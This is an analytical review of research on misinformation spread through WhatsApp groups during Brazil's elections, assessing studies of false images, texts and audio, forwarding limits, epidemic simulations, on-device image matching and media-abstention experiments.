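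False texts lasted longer than unchecked texts, but members took longer to repost them. The team had found a different pattern for images. About half of the false texts lasted at least 10 days, whereas most unchecked texts lasted no more than a day. Members reposted a false text within 3 minutes in 10% of cases, compared with about 20% for unchecked texts. Resende suggests that spammers may explain part of this difference, because they repeat their advertisements at short intervals. False texts also took longer to reach new groups, although members reposted them sooner within a group.

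Maros, Almeida and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Use of Audio Messages in WhatsApp Groups*, examined 28,593 audio messages that the same team had collected from 330 groups during both rounds of the election. They used audio fingerprints to identify 8,505 distinct recordings, transcribed the speech with software, and compared the transcripts with fact-checked claims. They then reviewed the 300 closest matches by hand and judged 100 to contain misinformation.

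On average, a false recording reached 9.46 groups and was shared by 13.51 users, compared with 2.51 groups and 2.95 users for an unchecked recording. Maros and colleagues describe the difference in groups as "376% more groups", but 9.46 is 3.8 times 2.51, or 277% more. They did not compare how quickly false and unchecked recordings spread. Across all campaign recordings, about 60% of the gaps between shares were under 3 hours, and half of the recordings stopped circulating within two days.

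In the studies of images, text and audio, known falsehoods reached more groups than other content. This may be because all three studies relied on fact-checkers, who tend to investigate content that is already popular. The studies disagree on whether falsehoods spread faster. Maros and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that members share both false images and false texts "more quickly", but for text this is true only within individual groups.

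### The people who posted the most

In *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp*, Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida (2021) studied the users who spread false content. They used data from 155 of the monitored groups, all active in each of the six weeks from 17 September to 28 October 2018. For each week, they linked users who had posted the same text, image, audio or video, and they labelled misinformation in the text, images and audio. These links are more informative than those in the 2019 paper, which connect any users who posted images in the same group.

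They then looked for pairs of users who had posted the same items much more often than expected by chance. These stronger links formed what they call the network's backbone, and within it they identified communities that often included users from different groups. Many of the most active spreaders of misinformation belonged to the backbone and had strong links to one another. But a large fraction of the users who shared misinformation were outside the backbone, and each of them shared less.

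In a given week, the 10 users who shared the most misinformation accounted for between 8% and 26% of it. This supports the idea that a few sources matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they were coordinating. Nobre and colleagues acknowledge that people may post the same items by arrangement, by coincidence or both. Some concentration would occur even if everyone's posts were equally likely to be false, because a few people post far more than everyone else. In the 2019 study's data, the most active user posted 1,612 images during the campaign, while the average user posted 10.

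The most active spreaders changed drastically from week to week, but they often belonged to the same groups. So watching those groups is probably a better way to find new false stories early than following a fixed list of users.

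## What remedies did the authors propose, and do they work?

The 2019 paper has "countermeasures" in its title and offers two: WhatsApp Monitor, the team's website for journalists, and a way for Facebook to show fewer people the web pages that contain misinformation images. Resende and colleagues did not propose a lower forwarding limit in the paper, though it is the best-known remedy associated with the team. They mention such limits only when they describe the app. Fabrício Benevenuto had argued for a lower limit in a newspaper in October 2018, and he and other UFMG researchers later proposed that WhatsApp check images on users' phones.

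### Helping journalists choose what to check

In 2018, journalists could not tell which rumours were spreading widely on WhatsApp. They also worried that debunking an obscure rumour in a respected newspaper would make it better known, as Benevenuto and Melo recall in *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*. WhatsApp Monitor ranked each day's images, videos, audio messages, links and long texts by how often group members had shared them. Journalists could also use it to see which groups an item had appeared in and to search the Web for copies of a picture, Poynter reported.

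By 2019, more than a hundred journalists and three fact-checking agencies had used the system. Benevenuto and Melo later put the figures for the 2018 election at hundreds of journalists and five agencies. These figures show that journalists wanted the tool, but not whether it reduced the spread of false stories. Benevenuto and Melo write that fact-checking has "little or no impact" in groups of political activists.

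Popularity is also a poor guide to whether an image is false. In *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp* (2023), Reis, Murai and colleagues trained a model to rank images by how likely they are to be false. The model uses 181 features of each image, including the words in it, who posted it first, how quickly people shared it and how many web pages contain it. Their data were 4,524 images from the 2018 election, including the 135 false ones in the 2020 dataset.

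A journalist using the model's ranking would have to check about 30% of the images to find 80% of the known false ones, compared with about 50% when starting with the most shared. In the tests, which used lists of 200 images with about six known false ones each, that means about 60 checks instead of 100. The model's top ten images included 1.7 known false ones on average, compared with about 1.1 among the ten most shared.

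The benefit is probably smaller for new rumours. The most informative feature was the number of web pages containing the image. The researchers do not say they excluded fact-checkers' pages from this count, so the model may partly have learned to recognise images that fact-checkers had already debunked. Another strong feature was how much an image was shared in its first three days, but most images have stopped circulating by then. The researchers added the ranking to WhatsApp Monitor but had not yet tested whether it helped fact-checkers in practice.

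### Demoting pages on Facebook

When Resende and colleagues wrote their paper, Facebook was already reducing the visibility of links to stories that fact-checkers had rated false, but those ratings didn't cover false claims that circulated as pictures. The team proposed using its image search to identify false images, so that Facebook could also demote links to the other pages that contained them.

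This would work on Facebook, but it would leave the copies on WhatsApp untouched. Facebook would also have to exempt the newspapers and politicians that had reproduced an image to deny it. Many false images would go undetected, since the search had missed most of those Lupa identified. The paper doesn't estimate how many links Facebook would have demoted or how many people would have seen them.

### The call for lower limits

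On 17 October 2018, between the two rounds of the election, the New York Times published an op-ed by Benevenuto, Lupa's director Cristina Tardáguila and Pablo Ortellado of the University of São Paulo. They asked WhatsApp to make three temporary changes before the runoff on 28 October, which Poynter lists:

- let users forward a message to no more than 5 chats, down from 20;
- reduce the number of contacts to whom a user could broadcast a new message, then 256;
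- set a limit below 256 on the number of members in new groups.

WhatsApp told Tardáguila that there was not enough time. Later that month Chris Daniels, then a WhatsApp vice president, gave the company's wider case in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*. He wrote that over 90% of messages in Brazil were one-to-one and that most groups had about six people. He argued that someone would need over 4,000 groups to reach a million people. He also noted that some politicians wanted to raise the forwarding limit to 200, and described other company measures, including removing hundreds of thousands of spam accounts and labelling forwarded messages.

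The 90% figure counts messages sent, but a message to a group has many recipients. If the other 10% of messages reached an average of nine people each, Brazilians would have received as many messages from groups as from individuals. One person also doesn't have to create 4,000 groups, because recipients can forward a message to groups that already exist. Suppose someone posts a picture in 20 full groups, which hold 5,120 people, and 200 of those people each forward it to 20 other full groups. If no groups overlap, the picture reaches about a million people in two steps.

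The same example shows why a lower limit could help. Five full groups hold 1,280 people. If the same proportion forward the picture, 50 people send it to 64,000 in the second step, a sixteenth as many as under the higher limit. The lower limit cuts the reach by a factor of four at each step, so its effect grows as the chain gets longer. Both totals are too high, because real groups are usually smaller and often share members.

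In January 2019, WhatsApp extended its five-chat forwarding limit worldwide. Benevenuto and Melo present this as following their op-ed, but WhatsApp had already introduced the limit in India in 2018, after rumours on the app led to lynchings. The op-ed may have added to the pressure, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the change.

### Simulating the limits

Melo and colleagues used an epidemic model to estimate the effect of the limits. It divides users into those who have not received a message (susceptible), those who have received it but not shared it (exposed), and those who have shared it (infected). The simulation starts with one infected user, who sends the message to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed, and each exposed person forwards the message with a certain probability. The researchers ran the model on networks of real groups in Brazil,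 India and Indonesia.

Low limits slowed the message but did not stop it. The size of the delay is unclear. According to the results section, limits can reduce the speed of spread by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). According to the conclusion, they can delay the spread by up to two orders (a hundredfold) compared with a limit of 256. The second figure may describe the most extreme case, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

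The message never stops spreading largely because the basic version of the model assumes that nobody loses interest. People who have received a message keep getting new chances to forward it, so even one with a forwarding probability of 0.001 eventually reaches every user in the connected network. This is a reason to trust the comparison between limits more than the conclusion that no limit can contain a message.

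Another version of the simulation ends the spread after a fixed number of rounds. With a forwarding limit of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and after 150 rounds nearly all had shared it. The researchers also used the delays between real posts to convert rounds into minutes. In one of these runs for Brazil, about half of the users had shared the message within roughly two days.

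These runs set the forwarding probability at 10%, which is very high. If one in ten recipients forwarded an image to another monitored group, a post in a group of 100 would lead to ten more, but members posted nearly 80% of the real images only once. Even if recipients also forwarded some of those images to private chats, which the team could not see, the simulated message is far more contagious than most real ones.

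A forwarding limit only affects people who want to send a message to more chats than it allows. Someone who belongs to three groups can forward a picture to all three under any of the limits tested. This may be why the limits slowed the spread most in the larger Indian network, where some users belonged to more than 300 groups.

The simulation can't replace a comparison of real messages before and after a limit changed. The Indian data were collected when the limit was five, and the Brazilian data when it was 20. Yet images reappeared faster in India, where more than half of the gaps between posts lasted ten minutes or less, compared with 20% in Brazil. But the researchers also found more automated, spam-like posting in India, so this comparison is weak evidence of the limit's effect.

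Melo and colleagues suggest going further during elections, with a "quarantine" that temporarily stops suspect content and messages from suspect users from spreading widely. Around the fiftieth round of the simulation, many users had received a message but not yet shared it, so blocking forwards then could still prevent much of the spread. The paper does not explain how WhatsApp would recognise suspect content in messages it cannot read.

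### Larger groups, communities and channels

WhatsApp tightened its rules again during the COVID-19 pandemic, limiting the most-forwarded messages to one chat at a time. The technology news site The Markup reported that before the 2022 election, Dario Durigan, WhatsApp's head of public policy in Brazil, cited the cut from 20 forwards to five as evidence that the company had learned from 2018.

By 2024, however, WhatsApp had also raised the maximum size of a group to 1,024 people and introduced communities, which link several groups so that a message can go to all of them at once. Benevenuto and Melo charge that some of the earlier restrictions therefore ended up being "just for the sake of appearances". The arithmetic partly supports them:

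| Chats per forward | Largest group | People in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (2018) | 256 | 5,120 |
| 5 (from January 2019) | 256 | 1,280 |
| 5 (with the larger groups) | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 1 (most-forwarded messages, with the larger groups) | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Larger groups restored exactly the maximum reach that an ordinary forward had lost under the limit of five. The maximum is still lower than in 2019 for a message that has already gone viral. Most groups are much smaller than the maximum size, so actual reach is usually lower. A determined user can forward the same message repeatedly, so the limits make mass forwarding slower and more tedious but not impossible.

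Communities also weaken the limits, because one post can reach several groups without anybody forwarding it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked WhatsApp to restrict broadcasts and communities around elections and to label viral messages "Highly forwarded: please verify". More than 16,000 people signed its appeal, according to Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections*.

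WhatsApp now also has channels, which let an administrator broadcast to any number of followers. *Exércitos de WhatsApp* (Barbosa, 2026) describes channels led by the politicians André Janones and Nikolas Ferreira as campaign weapons in the 2026 election. Followers receive posts directly from a channel, so a forwarding limit matters only when they pass a post on.

### Checking images on the phone

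The UFMG researchers' most ambitious proposal concerns images that fact-checkers have already debunked. Reis and colleagues suggested in 2020 that WhatsApp could recognise these on users' phones, where messages are not encrypted. On-device matching would work as follows:

1. WhatsApp keeps a list of perceptual hashes, or fingerprints, of debunked images.
2. The app stores the list on each phone and updates it regularly.
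3. When a user is about to send an image, the app calculates its fingerprint and looks for it in the list. If it finds a match, it shows a warning or refuses to send the image.
4. Otherwise, or if the user is allowed to continue, the app encrypts and sends the image as usual.
5. The recipient's phone decrypts the image and checks it again.
6. If there is a match, the app warns the recipient, says where fact-checkers examined the image, and may prevent further forwarding.

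To estimate the potential benefit, the researchers compared when images were fact-checked with when members of public groups posted them. In Brazil, 40.7% of 2,209 posts came after the first debunking. In India, 82.2% of 2,944 posts did, but one image accounted for almost half of these. Without it, the share falls to 71.7%.

Benevenuto and Melo wrote in 2024 that "most of the messages" in their groups had already been debunked when members shared them. The 2020 figures for Brazil don't support this. They cover only images that fact-checkers had found false, and fewer than half of the posts containing those images came after the debunking.

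The percentages are also close to the most that matching could have prevented directly among these posts. Reaching them would require the list to be updated immediately and the app to recognise and block every copy. A warning would stop fewer people. But blocking a post might also have prevented others in private chats, which the data don't include.

Matching would be least reliable for real photographs used out of context, which were common among the popular images Lupa examined in 2018. A fingerprint identifies the picture, so the app could also flag someone who uses the photograph correctly or sends it to a relative to explain that the story is false. In such cases, a warning that links to the fact-check would do less harm than a block.

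In *Bugs in our Pockets*, the security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) raise broader objections to software that scans messages on people's own devices. They were responding mainly to systems designed to help law enforcement, including Apple's plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse. They argue that encryption protects little if software has already searched the message. Users cannot verify what is on the list of banned material, and a government could press the company to add lawful material that officials dislike. Knowledgeable people can alter files to avoid detection, and attackers could exploit weaknesses in the scanning software.

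Some of these objections depend on what the app does after a match. Abelson and colleagues contrast scanning with antivirus software, which protects the device's owner. A system that only warns the user is closer to antivirus software than to the police systems they criticise. But Reis and colleagues also allow for blocking messages, and suggest that Facebook could collect statistics about users who repeatedly send debunked images. In those versions, the app would act against its user and report on them.

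Even a system that starts with warnings raises the concern that the list will be expanded. In 2024, Benevenuto and Melo suggested using the same design against child pornography and fake nudes shared in school groups. Those are serious harms, but the suggestion shows how easily a tool built for one kind of content can be put to other uses. They also propose giving control of the list to an independent network of fact-checkers, which would make political interference harder, but it would still be technically possible to add other images.

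The 2020 proposal predates *Bugs in our Pockets*, but Reis and colleagues did concede that new software on the phone creates "more potential for security breaches". They defended the idea as a middle ground between leaving misinformation alone and breaking encryption, and noted that WhatsApp already scanned unencrypted material such as profile photos. When Benevenuto and Melo restated the proposal in 2024, they said it would work without violating users' privacy but did not discuss the 2021 objections.

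### What less exposure achieves

Limits on forwarding aim to reduce how much misinformation people see. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied whether seeing less misinformation changed people's beliefs during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They recruited WhatsApp users through Facebook advertisements and paid them to avoid images, videos and audio on the app. Participants turned off automatic downloads and agreed not to open any media.

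In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do this for either three weeks or three days, and used the three-day group as the control. According to their slides, 773 people enrolled, and participants sent screenshots of WhatsApp's storage page to prove they were complying. A few days after the vote, the researchers asked them whether they had seen certain false rumours and true headlines, and whether they believed them.

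The three-week group recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false rumours than the control group. If recall follows a bell curve, that would move a typical participant from the middle of the control group to about its 35th percentile. The three-week group also recalled fewer true headlines, but by a smaller margin. The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged the rumours, in political polarisation or in well-being.

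If the groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed smaller effects. The average also combined opposite results. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received it became worse. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

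The experiment is only an indirect test of the UFMG team's remedies. It removed both true and false media, and only for volunteers, while their friends and relatives kept using the app normally. A forwarding limit affects everyone, so it could also change what people hear in conversation. A warning on a debunked image provides a correction, which the participants did not receive.

A follow-up covered elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks, participants either avoided media on WhatsApp or used the app for no more than ten minutes a day. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that they saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but also kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not change. Unlike in the 2022 experiment, their well-being improved, especially if they spent more time on offline activities.
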